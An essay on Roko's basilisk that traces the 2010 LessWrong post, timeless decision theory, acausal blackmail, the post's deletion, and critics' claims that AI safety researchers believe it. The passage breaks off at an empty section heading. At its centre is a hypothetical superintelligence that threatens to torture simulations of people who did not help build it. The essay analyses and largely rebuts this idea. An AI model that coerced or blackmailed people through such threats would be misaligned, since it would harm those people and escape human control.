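# Roko's basilisk and the claim that AI safety people believe it

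## What Roko argued in 2010 and why others rejected it

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a future artificial intelligence, even a well-meaning one, would have reason to punish people who knew it was possible and did not help to create it. Roko Mijic, writing as Roko, posted it on the internet forum LessWrong in July 2010. The forum's founder deleted it within hours, and the deletion made it famous. Critics have since cited the argument as something that LessWrong users and AI safety researchers believe. The usual retelling is a poor basis for judging that claim, because Roko's post was stranger and reached the opposite conclusion.

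### The forum, the institute and two ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum on reasoning and AI. Rob Bensinger notes in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that anyone with a few karma points (the site's tally of other users' approval) could publish there, so a post's appearance on the site did not mean that anyone besides its author agreed with it.

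Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aimed to bring about what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that would preserve what humans value. The institute relied on donors. According to the 2021 version of the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong, it once claimed to save eight lives per dollar. Claims like that raised the question of how much a decent person ought to give, and Roko was writing about it. The day before his famous post, he published "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", which dealt partly with donors whose partners had threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money.

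In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, and then pursue that. He named this goal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He soon described the proposal as obsolete, but people were still discussing it as the plan in 2010.

The other idea is timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice, which is easiest to explain through Newcomb's problem. A being called Omega, which almost always predicts people's choices correctly, sets out two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if Omega predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if Omega predicted that you would take both. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, you consider only what your choice can physically cause. Omega has already made its prediction and your choice can't change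 what is in the boxes, so you take both and get $1,000.

An agent following TDT takes only the opaque box and gets the million. It treats Omega's prediction and its own choice as two runs of the same reasoning, so it chooses as if "determining the output of the abstract computation" that it implements, according to the definition quoted in IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*.

Similar reasoning lets two agents cooperate without any contact. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Say they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theorists defect. But two exact copies of one agent will always choose alike, so each can only get $10 or $1. Agents who follow TDT, and know this about each other, cooperate. LessWrong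 users call this acausal trade because neither side physically affects the other.

Acausal blackmail replaces the offer with a threat, and the victim gives in because they can predict what the threatener will do. RationalWiki traces the concept, which Roko later used, to a March 2010 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong presented it as an implication of TDT as Yudkowsky had described the theory at an SIAI workshop.

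### The post of 23 July 2010

Roko called his post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It is dense, and part of it is about lottery tickets.

Roko supposes that the institute succeeds and a superintelligence guided by CEV comes to run the world. He calls this outcome a "positive singularity", meaning a runaway growth in machine intelligence that turns out well, and he calls the one AI in charge a "singleton". Such an AI would have reason to prefer an earlier start, because more than 150,000 people die every day and it might have prevented those deaths. Larger donations in 2010 could have made it arrive sooner.

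People in 2010 who work out that a future AI will punish those who held back have a reason to give more now, even though the AI cannot act on the past. So, Roko suggested, the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and gave less than 100% of their disposable income. It could punish even donors who had died, by building a simulation of each one, using it to predict what the person would do, and then punishing the simulation. Anyone who thinks of an accurate copy as a separate person can dismiss this threat, but Yudkowsky had argued on LessWrong that such a copy is you.

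The threat applies to few people, because the AI gains nothing by threatening someone who has never heard of existential risk and so cannot respond. Roko pictured a future of "fun and plenty" for those who ignored the problem and a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those working on it. People who have followed the argument are the most exposed, since they have come closest to modelling the AI and reacting to its threat, so reading the post brought a person closer to that group. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but thought a utilitarian AI might accept the injustice, because such an AI adds up everyone's welfare and will harm a few people for a large enough gain.

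The trick in the title was Roko's proposed way for individuals to escape. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favoured, every possible outcome happens in some branch. Roko argued that if you buy a lottery ticket, firmly resolved to donate any winnings, some version of you wins and donates a fortune, so you have kept your side of the bargain for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this, he answered "sure".

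Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this design, because it might torture the people who had tried hardest to make the future safe. In most retellings, the moral is instead that you had better help build it. A commenter named Gerard objected that threats of torture would bring a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" to the institute's gates, and no extra money. Bensinger quotes Roko's reply: "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." Roko wanted to replace CEV with some goal that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers".

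Bensinger made this point while defending LessWrong, but RationalWiki's editors, who were not defending it, also write that Roko was partly trying to expose a flaw in CEV. Bensinger leaves out that Roko, in the same post, looked to a lottery ticket to protect himself from the design he was arguing against.

### The objections

Other users promptly rejected the argument. Their simplest objection was that the AI would have no reason to carry out the punishment. By the time it exists, the potential donors of 2010 will already have given or not, so torturing simulations of them would use up resources without changing what they did.

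Under causal decision theory, that settles the matter. But Roko had built his argument on TDT, and an agent following TDT will sometimes act for no causal benefit, as when it leaves the $1,000 in the clear box. Yudkowsky conceded on Reddit in 2014 that believing rational agents can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma weakens the obvious reason for thinking the threat empty, though he had other reasons for dismissing it.

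One objection is that people don't know enough about the AI for the threat to work. In Newcomb's problem a near-perfect predictor predicts a human's choice, but Roko's story requires the human to predict the AI well enough that its real policy affects what the human does. Nobody in 2010 had the AI's source code or knew whether it would ever exist. Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to become a victim, even if they tried. Without that knowledge, the AI's best course is to let people believe the threat and then not use resources carrying it out. Other LessWrong users have pointed out that we don't know what a blackmailer would demand. There might be two rival AIs, each ready to punish anyone who helped the other.

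The remaining objection is that a person can refuse to give in. In his first furious reply to Roko, Yudkowsky said the obvious policy was to "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". Threatening someone who never gives in gains nothing, so nobody has a reason to do it. One commenter under Bensinger's post told believers in the basilisk that they had been "ripped off" in their acausal trade and should have held out for a vast reward in return for a halfhearted effort.

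Yudkowsky also thought from the start that Roko was wrong about CEV, because people do not want a torturer in charge and an AI that pursued what people want would not be one. RationalWiki quotes him putting the probability of a Friendly AI torturing people who had not helped it at "~0", and adding that he would build a different AI if he expected this of some design. Roko had made a similar recommendation.

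### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show how the objections fit together. In it, one donor's help adds 100 to the AI's result, and punishing the donor subtracts 1. The table gives the result under each of two policies.

| Situation | AI punishes those who refuse | AI never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| The AI already exists and the donor did not help | −1 | 0 |
| The donor foresees the AI's policy and obeys a real threat | 100 | 0 |
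| The donor refuses whatever the AI does | −1 | 0 |

The top row represents the objection about wasted resources. Roko's argument depends entirely on the middle row, where the AI gains 100 from the threat and spends nothing on punishment because the donor obeys. In the bottom row, the donor refuses to give in, so the threat is again a loss for the AI.

Real people would fall between the rows. Let *a* be the chance that a donor helps if the AI will punish refusal, and *b* the chance that the donor helps if it won't. On average, the punishing policy is worth 100*a* − (1 − *a*) and the harmless policy is worth 100*b*. Punishing is worth more only if 100(*a* − *b*) > 1 − *a*.

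So whether the AI has a reason to punish people depends on the gap between *a* and *b*, not on how frightened people were in 2010. Suppose fear of the basilisk moves half of all donors to help, but they would fear a harmless AI just as much because they cannot tell the two apart. Then *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and the AI that punishes gets 49.5, while the AI that leaves everyone alone gets 50.

However, if *a* is 0.5, any gap over half a percentage point makes punishment worthwhile, and a defender of Roko could fairly call that a low threshold. Critics have to reply that human guesses about an unbuilt AI do not track its real policy even that well. This seems right for the readers of 2010, since they were guessing whether the AI would exist as well as what it would do.

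None of this is a proof. Yudkowsky's paper on TDT is about 120 pages long, but RationalWiki's editors point out that he put off presenting the formal algorithm. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, later developed updateless decision theory, under which an agent picks the best overall policy instead of the best single act. This favours refusing threats, because a reputation for refusal is part of the policy, but the theory also lacks a complete formal statement. No one has shown whether agents following either theory would give in to blackmail.

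An agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. A complete decision theory would therefore have to make its followers keep good deals and refuse bad ones, but nobody has yet specified precisely how to tell them apart. The objection about knowledge applies whatever the right decision theory turns out to be, because the donor still has to know what the AI would do. A later LessWrong post, *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, revisits the usual counterarguments and argues that a human reader could still be vulnerable to the threat.

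### The deletion and the name

Yudkowsky replied angrily in the thread, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." In capitals, he told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only that could give them a motive to follow through. He said he was banning the post, partly to spare readers the kind of nightmares Roko had said one person at SIAI was having. Many outsiders later took the outburst as agreement with Roko's argument.

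Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours of its appearance, according to RationalWiki. He left a notice saying that the original had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that further comments on the topic would also be deleted, which they were. One angry user threatened to email right-wing bloggers for every censored post, hoping to provoke harmful regulation and make a catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky did not yield, and the ban lasted about five years. Bensinger told readers in October 2015 that it was no longer in effect.

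The name also comes from the thread, where a user called jimrandomh compared Roko's idea to the "basilisk" in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", an image that kills people who look at it. Langford had borrowed the word from the legendary serpent whose gaze kills. For some months LessWrong users called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post". The user cousin_it used the phrase "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, and it came into wider use toward the end of 2012.

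Roko deleted everything he had written on the site and left. He came back briefly a few months later to say "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas", and he put the small probability that troubled him at something like 1 in 500. He later debated AI risk with the podcaster Liron Shapira for two hours in *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!* (2025), which Metacast's listing dates to 17 March 2025. They spent about twelve minutes on the basilisk. According to Shapira's show notes, Roko now thinks that making AI safe is easy, that the fighting and chaos around building superintelligence are a serious danger, and that humanity's prospects are worse without AI. This is consistent with his position in 2010, when he objected to one design for an AI, not to AI as such.

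## Where the claim appears and what exactly it says

Critics who cite the basilisk seldom mention Roko's conclusion, and they use it to support different charges. The most serious is that people on LessWrong or in AI safety accept the argument. A milder charge is that it frightens them, which can be true even of someone who thinks it is nonsense. Some critics allege that people use it to raise money or find recruits. Others argue that, whether or not anyone believes the basilisk, it follows from these people's other ideas taken together, so those ideas must be absurd or a religion in disguise.

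Writers often slide from one charge to another within a paragraph, and evidence for a mild one ends up propping up a serious one.

### Belief

RationalWiki's page about LessWrong dates from 4 May 2010, eleven weeks before Roko's post, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. A few months after the post was deleted, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about an idea "so horrible" that it needed censoring. The editor wrote that merely knowing the idea made it more likely to come true, and that Yudkowsky kept everyone safe by deleting any post that contained it. The next sentence was "Yes they really do believe that."

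The paragraph survives as a quotation on LessWrong's wiki page *Roko's basilisk*, whose editors think the paragraph's author inferred the belief from Yudkowsky's comments. The paragraph doesn't mention an AI, a punishment or a donation, and its author may not have known what the forbidden idea was. It attributes to LessWrong the belief that the idea is dangerous to know, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky had written than the belief later critics had in mind.

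RationalWiki eventually gave the basilisk its own article, and by 2021 the wording was more careful. RationalWiki's editors wrote that "some people", mainly on LessWrong, took the argument "quite seriously". They conceded that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocated it as true, but objected that both advocated nearly all of its premises. They also named Michael Anissimov, once MIRI's advocacy director. He had left the institute by 2013, when he told fellow neoreactionaries (members of an anti-democratic movement on the online far right) that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously."

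You can take an idea seriously without accepting it, but Anissimov had a real connection to MIRI, and few critics cite even one person who did. According to LessWrong's wiki, outside sources have cited no evidence of serious concern except the moderation itself. That is a little unfair if it is meant to include RationalWiki.

David Auerbach brought the charge to a much larger audience in July 2014 with a Slate article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The passages that LessWrong's wiki reproduces are subtler than the title. Auerbach did not claim that LessWrong users expected the basilisk to appear, and he wrote that Yudkowsky censored the topic because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he thought the AI would exist. In Auerbach's account, if you are committed to TDT, thinking about the blackmail makes it more likely, because the AI gains something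 by threatening a person who reasons that way. The basilisk, on this account, threatens only people who believe all the preconditions and go along with the deal. Auerbach added that "at least some of the LessWrong members do believe all of the above".

The claim depends on that last sentence, and Bensinger complained that Auerbach had not addressed how many users, if any, it described. The sentence is also about premises, which may or may not commit anyone to the conclusion. Auerbach blurred this distinction when he passed on a friend's suggestion that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Bensinger took this to mean that Auerbach thought a significant number of users accepted Roko's reasoning, and did so because they were autistic.

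Twelve years later, critics were still relying on the Slate article. Carl Brown, who comments on software as Internet of Bugs, cites it in a passage that a statistics blogger reproduces in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026). Brown calls the basilisk a "belief" that is "even more unhinged than it sounds", and an example of the craziness underneath talk of superintelligence. He then concedes that some people in what he calls the Doomer community will say they don't believe any version of it, but argues that the story still shows how much power rationalists expect a superintelligence to have. He may well be right about that, since Roko's AI could rebuild dead donors from scratch. But someone can expect a future AI to have enormous power and still think Roko's argument fails. The blogger ignores Brown's concession and writes of "all these True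 Believers".

In *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, 9 September 2026), Albert Burneko used a vaguer word, calling the basilisk "popular" among hyper-rationalists, futurists and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources). This could mean that they accept it or only that they enjoy talking about it. Two engineers at the AI company Anthropic prompted the article by writing on Twitter that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone. One put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

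Burneko asks why people who think this go on building AI. He answers that they want the public to regard AI as inevitable, and to argue about how to build it instead of whether to. He calls this "the basic trick of Roko's Basilisk," in which you imagine a future, treat it as fixed, and then start obeying it.

The analogy has some force, and would even if neither engineer had heard of Roko, but it doesn't show that anyone believes the argument. The engineers were worried about extinction. An AI that kills everybody gives nobody a reason to help it, whereas the basilisk's threat only makes sense if the AI spares those who help. Burneko also mentions that one of the two engineers, Jacob Coxon, had quit Anthropic. In Burneko's own summary, the AI punishes people who foresaw it and refused to take part, so a believer would have a strong reason not to resign from an AI company.

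### Fear

The best evidence for the second charge is the email RationalWiki's editors received from distressed LessWrong readers. For a while RationalWiki was almost the only site discussing the basilisk, and readers who could not discuss it on LessWrong wrote to the editors for help. The editors say they created their article on the basilisk for this reason. It includes a long section for worried readers, with counterarguments, advice not to panic and a suggestion to see a therapist if the anxiety persists.

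According to the editors, these readers were upset even though they were "fairly sure intellectually that it's a silly problem". The editors, who had more direct knowledge of frightened people than the other critics, thus distinguished between fearing the idea and accepting it. They also report that some LessWrong posters tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that a future AI could not reconstruct and torture them. That sounds like more than passing unease, though "some" doesn't indicate how many people did this.

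Other accounts of the fear grew in the retelling. Roko had mentioned one person's nightmares, and Yudkowsky's deletion notice had mentioned harm to some readers. According to the Slate article, as Brown quotes it, Yudkowsky said that Roko had given nightmares to "several LessWrong users" and brought them "to the point of breakdown". Neither Roko's remark nor the notice mentions breakdowns. Auerbach may have been thinking of another comment, but Brown repeated the line in 2026, citing only Slate, and West Coast Stat Views went on to ask what had "terrorized" the believers.

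### Fundraising

In 2015, the introduction to RationalWiki's article described the basilisk as "an argument used to try and suggest" that people should adopt certain ideas about superintelligence, "or even donate money to them". Bensinger objected to the word "used", because nobody had ever cited an example of anyone using the argument that way.

Bensinger thought the mistake was partly one of logic. People who heard Roko's argument second-hand mistook a warning about what such an AI would do for advice to help build it. He cites Business Insider, which covered the basilisk in August 2014 and gave the moral as "You better help the robots make the world a better place". A writer for another site, Outer Places, wrote that Roko claimed everyone should work to appease an all-powerful AI. Neither line accuses anyone of asking for money, but a reader who has the moral backwards can easily imagine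 a fundraising scheme. Bensinger considered this a serious error, because owning a blog where somebody posted a bad argument is very different from using the argument to extort money.

By 2021, RationalWiki's editors had removed the word "used" from their introduction. They now wrote that the basilisk "suggests" people should weigh punishment against reward and give their support accordingly, which describes the argument rather than anyone's conduct. This is still a poor description of Roko's post. The closest their account of the aftermath comes to a fundraising example is MIRI's April 2014 request for LessWrong commenters to think up scary AI takeover scenarios for marketing. A story about an AI takeover is not a threat to torture people who don't donate, though critics can fairly dislike the request.

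Burneko's 2026 complaint has a similar gap. He suspects that cynical marketing is behind the warnings from Anthropic's staff, and jokes that if blogs had a two-percent chance of bringing the planets into alignment, you had better throw money at them. The danger described in those warnings is again extinction.

The clearest example of someone joining an AI project because of the argument is fictional. In an episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, which is on RationalWiki's list of the basilisk's appearances in popular culture, the programmer Gilfoyle agrees to work on a new AI because "our digital overlords will punish those of us who did not help them". Someone may have used the same argument on a real donor in private without leaving a public trace. But the burden of finding a real case falls on those who claim that people do this.

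### Absurdity, religion and bad company

For some critics it hardly matters whether anyone accepts the basilisk. RationalWiki's editors advise readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" in their heads, and "acausal trade" with "prayer". They also quote Auerbach's remark that the basilisk worried him less than people who "believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality", which suggests that his real target was LessWrong's utilitarian ethics. Wikipedia's article, *Roko's basilisk*, quotes him again on the idea that the singularity and the basilisk bring about "the equivalent of God itself". On The Last Word on Nothing, a blog by science writers, one contributor called the basilisk "basically the deal offered by most religions": support this all-powerful being or suffer for all eternity. (It is also the deal offered by a protection racket, apart from the eternity.)

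People usually compare the basilisk to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that you should live as a believer even if you are unsure that God exists, because you give up only something finite and might gain an infinite reward. The comparison is sound, and it counts against the basilisk because the standard reply to Pascal applies to both. That reply is that there are many possible gods, including some who would punish you for believing out of calculation, so the wager gives you no reason to favour his. RationalWiki's editors report that Roko made the comparison in 2020 and thought the same reply defeated his argument.

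Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies AI and religion, makes the comparison most carefully in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. She reads the episode as implicit religion, a term scholars use for secular commitments that work in some ways like religious ones. She is interested in how communities that set out to perfect human rationality, and that treat religion as an object of derision, produced a thought experiment indebted to older religious arguments and came to expect a superintelligence with a will of its own. She mentions "uproar and anxiety" on the forum, but her thesis concerns the form of the idea and of people's reactions to it. That thesis could be correct even if every LessWrong user had rejected Roko's argument, so it can't be used to estimate how many people believed it.

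In 2018 the basilisk appeared in celebrity news because of a pun. Elon Musk had thought of joking about "Rococo" and "Roko", looked it up, and found that the musician Grimes had already made the joke in her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood", which included a Marie Antoinette figure named Rococo Basilisk. He contacted her and they became a couple. An article about them in The Conversation discussed the thought experiment and Pascal's wager, but left open whether either of them took the basilisk seriously. The episode showed only that two famous people knew of the basilisk and found it funny.

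Even so, a New Statesman reviewer brought up the joke in 2025 when writing about Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, listing it among his links with unpleasant admirers, along with the investor Peter Thiel, an early funder of MIRI. This is guilt by association, and it doesn't depend on what Musk or anyone else thinks of the argument.

World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025) also discusses Thiel. The blogger, who calls AI a cult for technology investors, introduces him through a podcast in which he hesitated over a question about humanity. That hesitation doesn't show that he accepts acausal blackmail. Thiel would also be an odd representative of AI safety, since the New Statesman's reviewer quotes him as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist".

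The connection in Wikipedia's article is even looser. The article quotes Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in the rationalist community, commenting on the Zizians, a violent breakaway group. Salamon was worried that believing AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody is already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". That is a serious criticism from an insider, but in this comment she criticises all-or-nothing thinking about AI and doesn't mention the basilisk.

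### How the account spread

LessWrong's moderators removed discussions of the basilisk, so the people who knew most about the site's opinion of it could not give that opinion there. RationalWiki's editors note that the removed discussions were generally full of counterarguments. The ban therefore removed much of the evidence that users disagreed with Roko, and the gaps left in the threads made it look to visitors as if there was something to hide. Bensinger himself put a big part of the blame on LessWrong's moderation.

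RationalWiki provided an account of the basilisk when LessWrong did not. In June 2014, a month before Auerbach's article, someone posted about it on the community site MetaFilter under the title *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). The post opened with RationalWiki's sentences about psychological distress and people erasing evidence of themselves, almost word for word. That November the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and users in the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd* expected an influx of visitors. One pointed out that RationalWiki's page was at the top of Google's results and suggested that LessWrong might publish a page on what its users "actually think about the basilisk idea", which it still didn't have more than four years after Roko's post.

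Another user answered a newcomer's question, *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022), with a sarcastic version of the history. In this version, RationalWiki's editors concluded that a post on LessWrong must represent what all its users believe, everyone who googled LessWrong found RationalWiki's page, and every journalist who wrote about the rationalist community repeated the claim. The user called this citogenesis, the process by which a claim gains authority as writers copy it from one another. Bensinger had used the same word in 2015.

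Both men are clearly taking sides, and "every journalist" is an exaggeration. It is unclear, for instance, how much Auerbach relied on RationalWiki. But the MetaFilter post does show this kind of copying, and RationalWiki's editors agree that they were once almost alone in covering the subject. In 2020, a blogger on Freethought Blogs admitted in *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* that it was unclear how seriously LessWrong had taken the argument, but still recommended RationalWiki as "the definitive source on the subject".

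LessWrong published its own page on the basilisk in October 2015. Brown seems to have seen it, because the sentence he quotes about Yudkowsky banning the topic to avoid spreading "potential information hazards" matches one on LessWrong's wiki page word for word. The paragraph just above that sentence on the wiki page begins by stating that LessWrong broadly rejected Roko's argument, but the passage of Brown's that the statistics blogger reproduced leaves this out.

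## What the deletion and the shared ideas show about belief

Few critics can name anyone who accepted Roko's argument, so most infer the belief from something else, usually Yudkowsky's reaction. He shouted in capitals and banned the topic for five years, and they reason that people don't normally do that over an idea they consider nonsense. They conclude that he thought Roko was right, and that the users who looked up to him probably did too.

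### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2010

Yudkowsky's comment in the thread, which LessWrong's wiki editors reproduce, gives the critics a fair amount of evidence. He wrote that it takes real cleverness to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and that it disheartened him when people could do that but could not keep quiet about it. On a plain reading, he meant that Roko had come up with such a thought. In a closing note for puzzled readers, he added that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

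But Yudkowsky described a different danger from the one in Roko's post. Roko claimed that an AI guided by CEV would punish people who had given too little. Yudkowsky worried about blackmail by superintelligences in general, and he insisted that imagining one in enough detail could in principle give it a motive. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew "the sufficient detail", and wasn't sure that he knew it himself.

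Part of Yudkowsky's reply, written within hours of Roko's post, is strong evidence that he didn't agree with Roko. He wrote that people should leave any acausal trade worth making to a Friendly AI, which would probably also cancel out the effects of blackmail so that no superintelligence had a reason to attempt it. He was describing the Friendly AI, which is the blackmailer in Roko's scenario, as a protection against blackmail.

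Yudkowsky's deletion notice is harder for his defenders to explain. Singler (2016), in *Don't read this post*, quotes a sentence from it that most accounts leave out. He wrote that the harm to readers was reason enough to end the discussion even if "all issues discussed" turned out to be false, "which is hopefully the case". Most of that sentence justifies the ban whether or not Roko was right, but "hopefully" implies that Yudkowsky thought the issues might be real. "All issues discussed" covers more than Roko's claim about CEV, and Yudkowsky may have been thinking of acausal blackmail in general, but a reader in 2010 could easily have missed that.

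### The explanations of 2014

Yudkowsky explained himself at length on Reddit in August 2014, a few weeks after the Slate article and four years after the deletion. One of his comments is cited as being from 7 August, and Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* cites another in the same thread as being from 4 August.

Yudkowsky wrote that Roko had "caught [him] flatfooted", because Roko believed he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture people for having thought it, and had promptly put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky considered Roko so obviously wrong about CEV that he skipped that part and forgot to say so. He thought it didn't matter whether Roko's version was plausible, because he was concerned about the whole family of similar arguments. Some unknown variant might survive the objections that defeated Roko's version, and he could see no benefit to anyone in reading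 any of them.

Someone can coherently suppress an idea without believing it would cause harm, just as a chemistry teacher can confiscate a home-made explosive without thinking it would have gone off. If an idea has a chance *p* of causing harm *H*, and discussing it brings a benefit *B*, there is a case for keeping quiet whenever *pH* is greater than *B*. If *B* is zero, any chance of harm is enough, however small.

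One user defended LessWrong's ban by saying that the post was either false, in which case it deserved no protection, or true, in which case no informed person would want to see it. Another replied that the ban also removed true explanations of why the post was false. Frightened readers needed those explanations, and the ban stopped people on LessWrong from giving them.

A critic could rightly say that LessWrong's founder took the basilisk seriously by treating it as a hazard. He thought there was some chance that thinking a certain thought could expose a person to blackmail by a future machine, a possibility most people would give no weight. Even in 2014 he wrote about it with "some reluctance", and he held back further objections in case somebody found a way around the ones he had given.

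It doesn't follow that he thought the danger likely, let alone that he accepted Roko's argument. LessWrong users often act on possibilities they consider improbable. Some of them have signed up for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology can revive them. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that users who had signed up gave it, on average, a 12% chance of working. They were less confident than similar users who had not signed up. Anyone who looked at their contracts and concluded that they expected to be revived would be wrong about most of them. (The same habit makes people easier to frighten, since a sufficiently horrible threat can seem worth acting on at very long odds.)

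Yudkowsky's explanations deserve some suspicion because he wrote them four years later, while strangers were making fun of him. His remarks about Friendly AI in 2010 are one reason to believe him anyway. Another is the MetaFilter post *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, which appeared about seven weeks before the Reddit thread. Its author was not a defender of LessWrong, but reported that Yudkowsky "considers the basilisk would not work, but will not explain why".

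Yudkowsky's disbelief was public knowledge before he gave his reasons, and his silence about them caused much of the damage. In the *Todays xkcd* thread of November 2014, one LessWrong user said that the Reddit explanation had cleared things up and that Yudkowsky should have given it earlier. Another complained that the official position was "buried in comments with long chains of references" and could not compete with a well-formatted article, even a misleading one.

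Bensinger, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, thought the ban was a bad strategy whatever Yudkowsky believed. A loud public scolding was the wrong response if the argument looked repairable, and continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people about real information hazards if it didn't. This also weakens the case that the ban shows Yudkowsky believed the argument, because someone who was sure it worked would have had the strongest reason to delete it quietly. A reply under Bensinger's post suggests that Yudkowsky simply got angry at someone for breaking what he saw as a social norm, and that anger under time pressure leads to dumb decisions. Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko before deleting the post.

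Bensinger and the editors of LessWrong's wiki are insiders, and Bensinger was writing partly to announce the wiki page, so their accounts are not independent. They are mostly fair but favor the site in places. The editors describe the ban as part of "a general site policy" on information hazards. But while the ban was in force, one user offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would not ban another topic in the next twenty months, excluding things like spam and threats, which suggests that any such policy was rarely used.

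### Does timeless decision theory commit anyone to the basilisk?

Auerbach's argument in Slate doesn't rely on the ban. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some LessWrong users accept TDT.
2. TDT tells its followers to take account of agents they can't physically affect, as when two of them cooperate without contact.
3. Roko's AI makes its threat through the same kind of connection.
4. So users who accept TDT must accept that the threat has a hold on them.

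The first step is true, and accepting it doesn't require a strange attitude to torture. Freethought Blogs gives a second puzzle that TDT was supposed to solve. Suppose people who chew gum tend to have worse outcomes than people who don't, even though chewing gum is good for you. Evidential decision theory, which ranks choices by the outcomes that go with them, recommends avoiding gum, while causal decision theory recommends chewing it. Yudkowsky thought you should chew the gum and also take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, and neither theory recommends both. TDT was his attempt at a theory that did. As Bensinger points out, philosophers still disagree about such problems, so it is not eccentric to reject causal decision theory.

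The best case for the rest of the argument is an example from LessWrong's wiki page. Alice knows the complete source code of Bob, a program that will run after her time. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Bob follows causal decision theory, Alice can see from his code that he won't punish her, because she will already have made her decision. If he follows TDT, he recognises that Alice has in effect been running a copy of him in her head. His decision and her prediction of it are then the same thing, so his threat seems able to influence her before he runs.

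This reasoning leaves out a step. If Bob can take account of how Alice responds to threats, her way of responding also affects whether he makes any. If she never pays, he has no reason to threaten her. An agent known to cooperate with its own kind gets $10 instead of $1 in the prisoner's dilemma, but one known to pay blackmailers gets blackmailed more. TDT's followers can therefore ask in both cases what happens to them if others can predict how they act, and decide to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and refuse to pay blackmailers.

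A user in the xkcd thread asked what happens if the blackmailer commits itself to punishing people even when it has nothing to gain. The wiki's editors quote Yudkowsky's answer to a similar problem. Two players have $10 to divide, and one demands $6, threatening to leave both with nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, and so gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share. Making the commitment earlier doesn't help either. Yudkowsky was writing about races to commit first, not about Roko, and he only said he expected the reasoning to generalise.

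It may not generalise to a blackmailer that doesn't care what it gains. Say that Alice loses 50 if she gives in and 1,000 if she is punished. Refusing is better for her as long as the chance of punishment is below 5%. If she would lose a million, the chance has to be below 0.005%. With torture on the scale Roko had in mind, even a tiny probability could make giving in look sensible. But this problem isn't specific to TDT. An AI that punishes people regardless of incentives would worry a follower of causal decision theory just as much, and they would have to do the same calculation (and also consider AIs that punish people for giving in).

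None of this proves that TDT resists blackmail. The edit history of LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* includes an earlier version stating that it was "not clear" that theories of this kind can be blackmailed. The later version states that their ability to keep acausal promises "doesn't imply" that they can be. This rejects the inference more firmly but leaves open whether such theories can be blackmailed.

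The editors add that if agents following TDT turned out to give in to blackmail, this would suggest that TDT was not the best theory of rational choice. So even if someone proved that TDT leads to the basilisk, people would not have to accept the basilisk. They could give up TDT or repair it, just as Roko had wanted to replace CEV.

Only a fairly modest part of Auerbach's argument holds up. People who accepted TDT couldn't dismiss the basilisk as quickly as other people could, and in 2010 they had no finished theory to settle the matter. One user in the xkcd thread said he didn't care about the basilisk because he didn't take elaborate reasoning based on TDT too seriously, "but many here would say I should". This helps explain why some people felt uneasy, but it doesn't show that they agreed with Roko.

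### Trusting the same people about AI

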